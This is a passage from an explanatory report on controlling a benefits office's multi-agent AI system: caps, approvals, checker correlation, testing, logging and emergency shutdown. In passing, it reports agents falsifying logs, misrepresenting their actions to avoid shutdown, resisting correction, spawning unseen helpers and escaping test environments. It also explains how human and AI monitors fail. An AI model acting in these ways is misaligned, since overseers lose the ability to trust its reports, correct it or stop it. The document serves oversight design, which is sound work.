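When each agent worked to its own timetable, which spread their decisions over time, 400 agents crashed the market in 13% of runs instead of all of them, but 600 agents still crashed it in 97%.

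The freeze also interrupted normal trading. In an hour without a shock, it halted agents based on one model 0.6 times on average and agents based on another 2.4 times. A looser threshold reduced these false alarms to 0.2 and 1.5 per hour, with little loss of protection.

The market in this study always contained buyers who knew what the share was worth, so prices recovered once the agents stopped selling. A benefits office has no similar mechanism for recovering money paid in error. The study supports fast-acting limits outside the model, but its percentages do not apply to public services.

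### How limits go wrong

Limits can delay urgent work. If 600 claims enter the queue at nine o'clock and the cap is 10 payments a minute, the last claimant waits an hour, even if that person is facing eviction. The office could reserve 2 of the 10 payments for cases that staff mark as urgent. It should not let agents apply the mark, because an agent with a backlog might mark every case.

Limits can also push activity somewhere less suitable. If the office caps only the number of payments, an agent could combine several into one large transfer. If it caps only the size of each payment, an agent could split a large one. *ContinuityBench* (2026) recorded a version of this problem in tests of AI provider failures. A hundred tasks switched at the same moment to a backup provider that accepted only 15 requests a minute. The refused tasks all waited exactly two seconds and retried together, so the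 backup never recovered. The remedy was to make each wait longer than the last and add a random amount to it, a technique that also helps when many devices draw on one electricity network.

Several limits may trip together. Suppose the claimant database slows down and requests in all four compartments start to fail. Four breakers open within seconds, and benefits stop for everyone, even though the agents only needed to wait. If all four compartments then restart at once, the backlog can overload the database again. The office should restart one compartment at a time, and a slow database should reduce the agents' speed before it halts them.

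An outsider could trip a circuit breaker on purpose, for example by sending hundreds of defective claims until intake shuts down. A separate limit on each source of claims makes this harder. Staff also need a way to pay urgent claims by hand while the agents are idle. These payments need their own cap, because a forger who cannot get past the agents may try the emergency route instead.

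## Requiring approval from people or from other agents

Caps and circuit breakers limit how much agents can do, but a person or another agent has to examine a particular payment to judge whether it is right.

### Forms of approval

| Form | Example in the benefits office | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | A caseworker confirms every refusal | It takes the most staff time, and attention fades |
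| Approve a class of actions in advance | A manager lets the records agent fix misspelt street names if the postcode stays the same | The rule may cover cases that nobody had in mind |
| Review afterwards | Staff check a sample of yesterday's claim summaries | It comes too late for actions that staff cannot undo |
| Let agents check one another | A second agent compares each proposed decision with the claim | Both agents may make the same mistake |

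The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend requiring approval from several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and from both several agents and a person for high-stakes actions. Designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Otherwise an eligibility agent with high confidence in a wrong refusal could issue the refusal without a person's approval.

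The agencies do not define "moderate" or "high", so the office has to use its own risk ratings. It might rate a corrected date of birth as moderate and a change of bank details as high. The rule also does not set a minimum number of agents or require them to use different models, so three copies of one model would satisfy it.

When agents delegate, approval for one task can also be mistaken for approval of others. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a separate model approves or blocks actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a helper agent receives the lead agent's instructions where a user's request would normally appear, so anything the lead agent asks for looks authorised. The approving model therefore checks each task before the helper receives it, and checks the helper's actions again before its results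 return to the lead agent.

### How many reviewers an office needs

Suppose the agents of a large benefits office propose 1,200 decisions an hour and a caseworker needs 4 minutes to review one. Reviewing every decision would keep 80 caseworkers busy without a break. If software flags only the doubtful 5%, the number falls to four:

reviewers = decisions per hour × share flagged × minutes per review ÷ 60 = 1,200 × 0.05 × 4 ÷ 60 = 4

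Four reviewers would have no slack, and flagged cases do not arrive evenly. Keeping reviewers busy only 80% of the time requires 4 ÷ 0.8 = 5 people. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and review times, the average flagged case then waits about 2 minutes. If the share flagged rises from 5% to 6%, the five reviewers are busy 96% of the time and the average wait grows to 18 minutes.

If the flag rate doubles to 10%, 120 cases arrive each hour and five reviewers can handle only 75. The backlog grows by 45 cases an hour and reaches 360 by the end of an eight-hour day. Keeping the load at 80% would take ten reviewers. A sudden doubling is plausible because a new form or a model update can disrupt all the agents at once. Reid and colleagues list oversight becoming overloaded before people can intervene as one of the dangers of multi-agent systems.

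Without more staff, the five reviewers could keep up only by cutting each review from 4 minutes to 2.5. The office should decide in advance that agents will slow down when the queue reaches a set length, and that no case will proceed just because nobody has reviewed it.

Reviewers who see only flagged cases don't find out about errors in the unflagged ones. Checking a random 1% of the other 1,140 decisions each hour would add about 11 cases and 46 minutes of work. The office would need a sixth reviewer, but it could then estimate how many errors get through.

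### What a second checker adds

If two agents check every decision and either can stop it, an error gets through only when both miss it. Suppose each misses 5% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, or one error in 400. If their misses are correlated, the share is larger:

share that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share of errors that each checker misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they miss errors independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.5, both checkers miss 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 2.6% of errors. The second checker then roughly halves the number of missed errors, instead of cutting it to a twentieth as it would if the misses were independent.

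#### How often language models share errors

The earlier figure of 60% comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). It is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers would have matched 33% of the time. On a second set of questions, the models matched 42% of the time, against 13% by chance. Models from the same developer matched more often, as did more accurate models. These percentages are not values of ρ, because they leave out questions that at least one model got right.

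Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, later measured ρ itself by asking nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences related to each other. The average ρ was 0.39. A panel of n models with average correlation ρ is worth about n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes, which here is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. People disagree on many of the questions, so clearer cases should produce fewer errors, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 votes on the questions that people found easiest.

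Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested the common advice to use models from different families by reading each model's judgement of true and false claims from its internal activity. Different-family pairs had a lower correlation than same-family pairs (0.26 versus 0.36), but they still jointly accepted 8.9% of false claims, versus 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the models, different-family pairs did slightly worse.

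*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 among 15 recent models on two sets of questions. The table applies the measured correlations to two checkers that each miss 5% of errors. The studies had different error rates, so the last column is illustrative.

| Correlation between checkers | ρ | Errors that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 0.25% |
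| Gorbett and colleagues, different families | 0.26 | 1.5% |
| Gorbett and colleagues, same family | 0.36 | 2.0% |
| Kohli, nine models | 0.39 | 2.1% |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.46 | 2.4% |

Improving the checkers' accuracy helps more here than varying their families. Using checkers from different families instead of the same one cuts joint misses from 2.0% to 1.5%, while halving each checker's miss rate, with ρ still at 0.36, cuts them to 0.9%.

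The members of larger panels also fail together more often than the correlation between pairs suggests. Chen gave 67 models the same mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on 5.2% of them, about 2.5 times the share that the pairwise correlations implied.

#### Evidence that different checkers help

Other tests are more encouraging. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to a range of AI systems. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. In each of the seven errors that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information. An office should therefore use ordinary software to check that a claim includes every required document.

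*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports that the errors of three leading models overlapped by only 16% to 21% when they checked agents' work. Even with this little overlap, the models' errors may not be close to independent. If two checkers each miss 5% of errors, and both miss a fifth of the errors that at least one of them misses, the correlation between their misses (ρ) is about 0.3.

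Using several checkers helps because an objection from any one of them prompts a review, but this also adds false alarms. If two checkers each wrongly object to 3% of correct decisions, independently of each other, at least one of them will object to 5.9% of correct decisions. A second checker could therefore nearly double the false alarms that caseworkers have to review.

#### Giving the second checker different evidence

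Two different models can make the same mistake if both rely on the same forged letter, so one check should use evidence the letter could not have influenced, such as a phone call to the claimant. The checker should also not see the first agent's arguments. Anthropic, for example, withholds the coding agent's explanations from the approving model so that the agent cannot persuade that model to make a bad decision.

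The office can find some shared mistakes even when it does not know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "x > y" and "x < y". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one, so two models that do this share an error. Depending on the data, this test exposed 30–78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It cannot detect errors when models consistently choose the wrong claim, so the true number of shared errors may be higher than the test shows.

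### How well people review agents' actions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments on human approval. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and approve its commands. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it.

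Testers rejected the dangerous command only 13.6% of the time. Their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The approving model blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six that the model had missed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. Their misses were nearly independent of the model's, with a correlation of about 0.09 by the general version of the formula above, but the testers added little because they missed so much.

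The study has clear weaknesses as evidence about caseworkers. Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. The model also did somewhat worse in Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to the action.

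People did better in an experiment with everyday tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant for a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Form of approval | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests for approval per person |
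|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 59.6% | 18.0 |
| A model decides which actions to ask about | 53.9% | 10.0 |
| Set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 |

Rules set in advance did worst because participants rarely used them to allow or forbid actions. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, but 81% of their rules were "ask". When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% among participants who were asked about every action. Some of this difference may come from recruitment, since Yan added participants to the advance-rules group after the initial random assignment. Some of the unrequested actions were fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

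*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' code in real work, using 11,429 reviews from 2025. The approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's earliest and latest reviews. Approval of code written by humans fell over the same months, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient towards all code. But the agents' code may have improved, and the study did not measure its quality directly.

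### Can approval be more than routine?

Critics argue that human approval soon becomes a formality that shifts blame to the reviewer and prevents few errors. The stronger evidence for this is the drop from 17% to 5% in the experiment, because every tester faced a command that deserved rejection. In Anthropic's data from actual use, users approve 97% of individual requests, but that figure is weak evidence by itself because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

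Defenders reply that these reviewers had too many requests and too little reason to refuse. Users of the same coding agent reject 39% of the plans it presents. A plan gives them a real choice, although they may often reject it because they prefer another approach rather than because the plan is dangerous. The dispute depends on whether better working conditions can keep reviewers attentive for months, which none of these studies tested directly.

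#### Planted test cases

An office can measure reviewers' attention by mixing known errors into their queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto baggage screeners' monitors. The payment system must block any planted case that a reviewer approves.

With 60 flagged cases an hour, each of five reviewers sees about 96 in an eight-hour day. Planting two test cases a day for each reviewer would give 40 per reviewer in a month. If a reviewer catches 36 of them, the true catch rate probably lies between 76% and 97%, too wide a range for ranking staff. If the whole team catches the same share of its 200 test cases, the range narrows to about 85–94%. If the team catches only 14%, as Anthropic's testers did, the office should not rely on the team's approval for payments that it cannot recover.

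AI reviewers need the same tests. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model checked figures in financial summaries written by another AI. When told that the error rate was 3%, although it was 30%, the model looked up about seven fewer figures per summary.

#### Time and authority to refuse

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that reviewers need to know that they may overrule the system, to practice on cases where it is wrong, to have relevant information when they decide, and to be able to refuse without harming their careers. A target for cases closed per hour can put reviewers who refuse at a disadvantage. If an approval takes one click and a refusal takes ten minutes of explanation, reviewers who refuse more often will close fewer cases. The office should count both approvals and refusals as completed work and allow extra time for refusals.

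Training may also reduce over-reliance on AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US military academy at West Point were less inclined to over-rely on it than members of the public. The cadets may have differed from the public in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that training was the cause.

#### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

Yan's results show that reducing the number of requests, the most popular remedy, is not enough. People with advance rules received 39% fewer requests than those who approved everything, but they also blocked fewer unrequested actions. The office should settle what it can with firm rules, such as the block on payments to unverified accounts, and send staff only the cases that need judgement.

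Each request should also show what the action would change. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative, often because it showed a technical command instead of its effect. For example, a caseworker should see "send $400 a month to a new account, which nobody has confirmed" rather than the name of a database operation.

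A clearer display does not guarantee better decisions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a design that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. An office that judged such a display by speed or staff satisfaction would wrongly conclude that it had improved oversight, so it should instead test whether staff catch errors planted on purpose.

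The order of steps may also matter. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) recommends that people make key decisions before they can see the results that follow from them. A caseworker could read the medical evidence and record a view before seeing that two agents had proposed a refusal. This would take longer, so the office might reserve it for refusals and other decisions that could leave someone without money. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals, but have not tested either measure.

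Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This is consistent with its own results, because the experiment tested people clicking through a long series of mostly routine requests. It is not yet known how much more a trained reviewer would catch with ten cases a day and time to examine each.

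## Testing, monitoring and stopping the whole system

Each control in the benefits office may pass its own test and still fail once all the agents are running. The office therefore has to test the agents together, monitor the whole group while it runs, and be able to stop every agent at once.

### Testing the agents together

Testing the intake and records agents separately cannot show what happens when the intake agent misreads a letter and asks the records agent for the wrong change. Reid and colleagues add that failures between agents often take time to appear and grow, so a test of one answer to one question usually misses them. They recommend setting up all the agents as they will work in practice and having them interact over many rounds in an isolated environment.

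The office cannot test every group of its 23 agents, which form 253 pairs and 1,771 groups of three. But the agents have only four roles, so staff can test all 11 combinations of two or more roles. Reid and colleagues advise starting with few agents and few permitted actions, then adding more as confidence in the controls grows. The office could run one payment agent, then two, then 20. Even a second payment agent adds a risk, because both agents might take the same claim from the queue and pay it twice.

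In a simulation, software stands in for the claimants, the bank and the databases. Staff can create events too rare or harmful to wait for, such as a factory closure that brings in 2,000 similar claims in one morning. But invented claimants tend to be tidier than real ones. Reid and colleagues warn of a wide gap between the simplified systems that testers evaluate and the way systems behave in use.

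Replaying past cases tests the agents on the blurred scans and contradictory dates found in real files. Experienced caseworkers should work out the right answers afresh, because some of the original decisions were probably wrong, and staff then compare the agents' results with those answers. An old file contains only the information collected at the time, so if the intake agent asks for a payslip that nobody requested, staff must either invent a reply or end the run there.

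Staff can also test the system by deliberately introducing faults. Reid and colleagues recommend doing this where agents hand over work or use a shared service, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, amplifies it or recovers from it.

| Fault that staff introduce | Result that would pass |
|---|---|
| Switch off the eligibility agent | Claims wait, and no other agent invents a decision |
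| Put a false date in a claim summary | A check against the original form catches it |
| Delay the bank's replies by ten minutes | Payment agents wait and do not send the money again |
| Give two databases different addresses for one claimant | An agent asks staff which is right |
| Send a message with half its fields missing | The receiving software rejects it |

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend varying which other agents are present and when the evaluation takes place. This can help locate a fault. Suppose the records agent makes 2 wrong changes per 1,000 when it works alone, 3 when the intake agent is present and 21 once the eligibility agent joins. The cause is probably something the eligibility agent adds, such as a note in a shared file, even if the two never exchange messages. Models may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, so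 staff should keep comparing test results with live ones.

### What a clean test proves

If every run has the same chance p of failing, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean test leaves plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, an office that has seen no failures in 1,000 runs can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. At 10,000 cases a day, that still allows up to 30 failures a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, the office would need 30,000 runs without a failure.

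Repeating the same cases adds less evidence than it seems to. If staff run 50 old claims 20 times each, they get 1,000 runs, but runs of the same claim tend to succeed or fail together. If the correlation between those runs is 0.5, the formula for correlated votes gives the equivalent of 1,000 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 95 independent runs. The plausible failure rate is then about 3%, ten times higher than it would be with 1,000 independent runs.

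Simulations provide even fewer tests of failures that involve the whole group. A simulated Monday with 10,000 claims tests only once whether a Monday backlog can set off duplicate payments across all 20 payment agents. After ten simulated days without such a failure, the chance of one on any given day could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To be equally confident that these failures would happen on less than one day a year, the office would need about 1,100 days without one.

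Reid and colleagues note that testing on this scale can become too expensive, because the number of possible situations grows so fast with the number of agents. Staff can avoid part of this problem by causing a rare failure deliberately. This doesn't show how often the failure would normally happen, but if the controls contain it in all of 60 test runs, staff can be 95% confident that the controls contain it at least 95% of the time.

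### Widening and withdrawing autonomy

The six agencies recommend giving agents more independence in steps, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to extend or withdraw it. They give no thresholds, so the office should set its own before the trial starts, because afterwards someone will have an interest in defending the project. The stages below are for one task, in which the records agent corrects misspelt street names.

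| Stage | What the agent may do | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Change copies of old files | The system passes every fault test with all four roles present |
| 2 | Propose live changes, which staff make themselves | No serious error in 3,000 checked proposals |
| 3 | Make each change after a caseworker approves it | No serious error in 3,000 more, and caseworkers catch at least 90% of planted errors |
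| 4 | Make changes under a daily cap while staff check a sample | This is the last stage, and bank details stay with staff |

If the office can tolerate one serious error in 1,000 changes, the rule of three gives the figure of 3,000. An agent that makes only one serious error in 10,000 changes would still fail the 3,000-change test about a quarter of the time. A longer test that permits one serious error in 4,750 changes gives the same assurance, and the same agent would pass it 92% of the time.

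If an agent fails the test, the office's staff should find and fix the cause before starting the test again. Repeating the test without a fix makes the agent more likely to pass by chance. An agent with an error rate of one in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing the 3,000-case test on a single attempt, but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three attempts.

Withdrawal has to be faster than promotion. The agencies recommend protocols that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. The office could set these triggers:

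- A serious error or an attempt at a forbidden action moves the agent back one stage at once.
- A new model, tool, supplier or link moves it back to stage 1.
- If caseworkers catch fewer than 90% of planted errors, the agent returns to stage 2.
- A gap in the log pauses the agent until logging resumes.

The second trigger must also cover changes to the other agents an agent interacts with. A records agent qualifies for stage 4 only with the version of the intake agent it has worked with, because the next version may send different requests.

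Reid and colleagues suggest that an organisation might evaluate an agent somewhat like an apprentice, by gathering evidence over time instead of deciding everything in one assessment. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because nobody can discipline an AI agent or hold it answerable. A named manager should therefore sign each promotion and answer for it.

### Keeping a common log

Once agents handle real claims, staff need one record that covers all of them. The six agencies recommend a unified log of every interaction between agents. Each entry should identify the earlier entries that the agent relied on and the grant of authority it acted under. Here the intake agent has misread "Mile Lane" in a handwritten letter:

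| Entry | Who acted | What happened | Relied on | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | Scanning software | Stored the letter | None | Standing rule |
| 102 | Intake agent | Read the street as "Mill Lane" and asked for a correction | 101 | Caseworker A's grant to process letters |
| 103 | Records agent | Changed "Mile Lane" to "Mill Lane" | 102 | The same grant, narrowed to street names |
| 104 | Payment agent 7 | Posted a $400 cheque to Mill Lane | 103 and 88 | Caseworker B's approval, in entry 88 |

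When the cheque goes missing, staff can work back from entry 104 to the letter, because the log covers what each agent reads as well as its messages. Entry 102 records both the agent's input and what the agent took it to mean, which Reid and colleagues also recommend.

Agents should not be able to write to or edit the log. The software that carries their requests should make the entries, because agents can falsify their own records, as they did at OpenAI. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, asks in a readiness checklist whether an organisation could prove that nobody had tampered with its evidence, or could only say that it had found no sign of tampering. The office could get closer to proof by storing with each entry a short digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry would then invalidate every later fingerprint. The office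 would also need to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outside body each day, or an intruder could recalculate the whole series.

The log can grow too large to use. The agencies point out that long chains of reasoning and repeated background text fill logs with material of little value. The office could store each document once and refer to it by number in the log.

### Measuring the whole group

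The office needs to measure the agents' behavior as a group, because reading entries one at a time would not reveal a loop in which every message looks reasonable.

| Measure | Warning sign | Possible fault | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages per finished case | It rises from 6 to 30 | Agents keep reacting to one another | A batch of difficult claims |
| Fan-out, the number of agents that use one output | Fifteen agents read a note that normally has two readers | An error or a planted instruction is spreading | A new reference document |
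| Agreement between an agent and its checker | It rises from 92% to 99.8% | The checker copies the agent, or both now use one model | Easier cases |
| Running agents compared with the registry | 31 are running and 23 are on the list | Agents are creating helpers without control | A late update to the registry |

Counting messages per finished case works better than counting all messages, because a busy day raises the total even when nothing is wrong.

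Rising agreement between an agent and its checker can be a warning sign. If the two usually disagree on 8% of cases, staff should expect about 40 disagreements in 500 cases. Finding only one suggests that the checker is no longer independent of the agent.

Most alarms on these measures will be false. Suppose the office tests five measures every hour, and each gives a false alarm 1% of the time. That makes 5 × 24 × 0.01 = 1.2 false alarms a day. If a real fault occurs once in 60 days, only one alarm in 73 is real. Staff who investigate 72 false alarms in a row may well ignore the next one, so most alarms should lead to a response that causes little disruption and can be reversed, such as a short pause.

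Ordinary software can calculate all of these measures, and it does not share a language model's blind spots. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading AI companies relied almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models during tests because of the volume of data. US guidance published that month cautions against relying on AI monitors alone. An office could use an AI model to search the log for odd behaviour while ordinary software uses simple counts to trigger the pause.

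### Why the cause can be hard to assign

Reid and colleagues give three reasons why investigators may be unable to tell which agent caused a failure. The record may be incomplete, for instance if the payment system and the claimant database number their cases differently. The record may be complete but the decisive step still unclear. Or there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many reasonable actions together, as when 20 payment agents each retry a slow request and their retries overload the database.

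The missing cheque is a case of the second kind. The intake agent misread the handwriting, but the records agent could also have noticed that the postcode contained no Mill Lane. Staff can test both explanations by rerunning the case with one step changed. They need many reruns because an agent may act differently each time on the same input. Suppose the cheque goes to the wrong street in 90 of 100 ordinary reruns, in 4 of 100 when staff correct the intake agent's reading, and in 6 of 100 when software checks the street against the postcode. Each change prevents over 90% of the errors, so it makes no sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%. The postcode check would also catch other misreadings.

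For such investigations, the six agencies recommend Causal Analysis using System Theory (CAST), a method related to STPA. CAST examines how the whole system allowed the failure instead of looking for one faulty part.

It should be possible to establish who is responsible for a failure before its technical cause is known. Reid and colleagues suggest assigning accountability to roles in advance, such as the owner of a system or the person who approves its use. They also suggest asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened in selected finished cases. If caseworkers need two days to explain an ordinary payment, they will not be able to explain a disputed one quickly.

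The problem is harder when a failure crosses into another organisation. The bank keeps its own logs, and they are not linked to the office's unless the two have agreed on shared case numbers and access to records.

### Where the time to stop goes

The loss bound used earlier depends on how many minutes pass before the agents stop. Those minutes have three parts:

time to stop = detection + decision + effect

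Detection lasts from the first wrong action until someone or something notices it. Decision lasts from then until a person or program orders the stop, and effect lasts from the order until the last agent has stopped acting. The table shows one plausible split of the office's 30 minutes and compares improvements, with a shared cap of 10 payments a minute.

| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Effect | Payments before the stop |
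|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 18 min | 10 min | 2 min | 300 |
| Faster withdrawal of credentials | 18 min | 10 min | 30 sec | 285 |
| A duty officer may pause payments alone | 18 min | 2 min | 2 min | 220 |
| Software compares payments with approvals every minute and pauses them itself | 1 min | None | 2 min | 30 |

A better off-switch barely helps an office that takes 18 minutes to notice the fault. The last arrangement is by far the best here, but it works only for faults that the comparison can detect, so it would not stop a payment on a wrongly approved claim.

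Decisions about interrupting a public service often take a long time because nobody knows who may make them. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the FBI's 90-day Countershift campaign urges security teams to settle in advance who can approve such actions. Saul (2026), who manages a team at Amazon Web Services that helps customers respond to incidents, advises preparing a decision tree that sets out what staff can isolate without breaking the live service and the consequences of doing nothing.

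By that calculation, a duty officer overseeing payments should pause them first and investigate afterwards. At ten $400 payments a minute, investigating for ten minutes before pausing could cost $40,000 if the fault is real. Even if only one alarm in 73 is real, waiting costs about $550 per alarm on average, while a pause only delays about 100 payments by ten minutes.

The office should use drills to measure how long it takes to stop the system, from when staff introduce a fault to the last agent action in the log. The drills should include one at night, and the office should plan around the slowest. SANS also asks whether an organisation has rehearsed two or more serious incidents in the same week, which would show whether everything depends on one person.

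### Stopping every agent

Staff should first shut down the only program that holds the payment credentials. This takes one action and does not depend on the agents' cooperation, which matters because the six agencies warn that an agent may misrepresent what it is doing to avoid a shutdown. The agents will still be running, but they can no longer move money.

Next, staff have to prevent new agents from appearing. Many systems include an ordinary program that restarts anything that crashes, and it would replace each agent as fast as staff stopped it. Staff should turn that program off and block the registration of helpers.

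The office revokes the keys and access tokens of every agent and helper. Reid and colleagues describe orphaned helpers, which keep working unseen after the agent that created them has stopped. They recommend that each lead agent pass a shutdown signal to its helpers, and that each helper have a limited lifespan. A crashed lead agent cannot send a signal, so the office should also revoke access directly from the registry.

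Short-lived permissions make this easier. If every agent's permission lasts 60 seconds and a central service has to renew it, staff need only stop the renewals. Every agent, including any helper that staff have forgotten, then loses access within a minute, provided that every service checks the expiry time. Under the shared cap, the agents could release about 10 more payments in that minute. However, all work would halt if the renewal service failed.

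**Cutting network access** works even on agents that hold a credential nobody knew about. But it can cut off the log and the stop signal, so both need a separate connection. It does not stop work already on another organisation's computers, so staff need a telephone number for the person there who can stop it.

**Clearing queued work.** Stopped agents leave behind unread messages, scheduled retries and payment files waiting at the bank. If nobody clears these, the old instructions may run as soon as the system restarts. Staff should move the queue to a holding area instead of deleting it, because it contains evidence as well as genuine claims. They then sort the items into not started, complete and in doubt. A payment is in doubt if an agent sent it to the bank but stopped before recording the result. Sending it again could duplicate the payment, so each payment needs a unique number that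 the bank can look up.

**Reaching a safe state.** A safe state is the condition the office keeps the system in while the agents are stopped or out of contact. It rarely means switching everything off, because claimants still have rent to pay. At the benefits office, it might mean that nobody can change bank details, no new refusals go out, ordinary software repeats last month's approved payments, and staff pay urgent new claims by hand. Operators of physical plant also need a way to run it by hand. Staff should confirm the state from the log, the bank's records and the list of running programs, since an agent's report that it has stopped is poor evidence.

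### When one agent stops and the others continue

Stopping only the agent that looks faulty can cause a new failure if the other agents respond badly to its absence, even though this may seem more careful than stopping the whole system.

| Agent that stops | What may happen next | Rule that prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| A checking agent | Payments continue because nothing objects to them | Require a recorded approval, so that silence blocks the payment |
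| The records agent, halfway through a change | Payment agents use a new name with an old account | Save all the fields together or none of them |
| A lead agent | Its helpers finish a task that staff have cancelled | Send the stop to helpers, and let their permissions expire |
| One payment agent | Another takes over its claim and pays it again | Give each payment a unique number |

The map of links shows which agents need to pause together. Staff start with the agent they want to stop and add every agent that uses its output or depends on its checks. They then do the same for each agent they add, until the list stops growing. If the list includes every agent in the office, the office probably has too few compartments.

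The order in which the office stops its agents also matters. If intake stops first, the payment agents can keep acting on errors it has already passed along. The office should stop payments first and then work back towards intake. Claims will pile up in the meantime, but staff can deal with a backlog more easily than with a wrong payment.

### What staff can and cannot undo

The common log lets staff reverse particular errors instead of restoring a whole database and losing later work. If the records agent made 240 changes in two hours and 18 of them relied on one misread form, staff can follow the links and reverse those 18. They must also trace what other agents did with the wrong entries.

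The office also has to restore the agents' memories, shared notes and queues, because an agent that remembers the wrong street may "correct" the file again. In the AI Village case, Reid and colleagues attribute the agents' resistance to correction partly to their persistent memory and stored files. The office should therefore keep copies of the database, the memories and the agents' settings from the same moment, and practise restoring them together.

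Actions that have left the organisation are harder to reverse. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation cannot by itself reverse a binding commitment to another organisation or recall data it has transferred. It must rely on cooperation, a contract or the courts, all of which are far slower than agents. The bank may return a payment that nobody has withdrawn, but the office cannot make a stranger forget a claimant's medical history or undo a decision that someone made because of a false refusal, such as giving up a flat. It can only tell the person quickly, correct the record and pay for the damage.

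Before restarting, staff should reproduce the original fault in the test environment and confirm that the controls now contain it. The agents should then return at an earlier stage of autonomy. If staff never found the cause, people should keep doing the tasks it could affect.

### The October 2026 incident practices

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST, the NSA and CISA, is the closest thing to an official procedure for such events. The NSA is a US intelligence agency that also protects military and other sensitive networks, and CISA is the US agency for civilian cyber defence. The document sets out ten voluntary practices. It came out after a summer in which models from several companies escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems.

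| Stage | Practices | What the benefits office could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Restrict links between agents and hold drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Plant faults and see whether alarms sound |
| Respond | 5. Evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down activity | Preserve the log and close the payment program |
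| Recover | 7. Stronger containment before agents resume | Repeat the fault test, then restart at an earlier stage |
| Report | 8. Affected parties; 9. Government; 10. The public | Tell claimants, the responsible authorities and other offices |

For groups of agents, NIST, NSA and CISA advise using computing infrastructure only once where possible, limiting agents to intended channels, and looking for places where agents could leave material behind or communicate without permission. They also advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. Johnson reports that the agencies also encourage policies on when to take a model or test offline, and want executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart, once they know the risks.

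#### What counts as an incident

A control incident occurs when one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, including those that define the agents' task or protect human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. A near-miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The harm need not involve hacking, and NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions and the unauthorised movement of physical equipment as examples.

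| Event in the benefits office | Classification |
|---|---|
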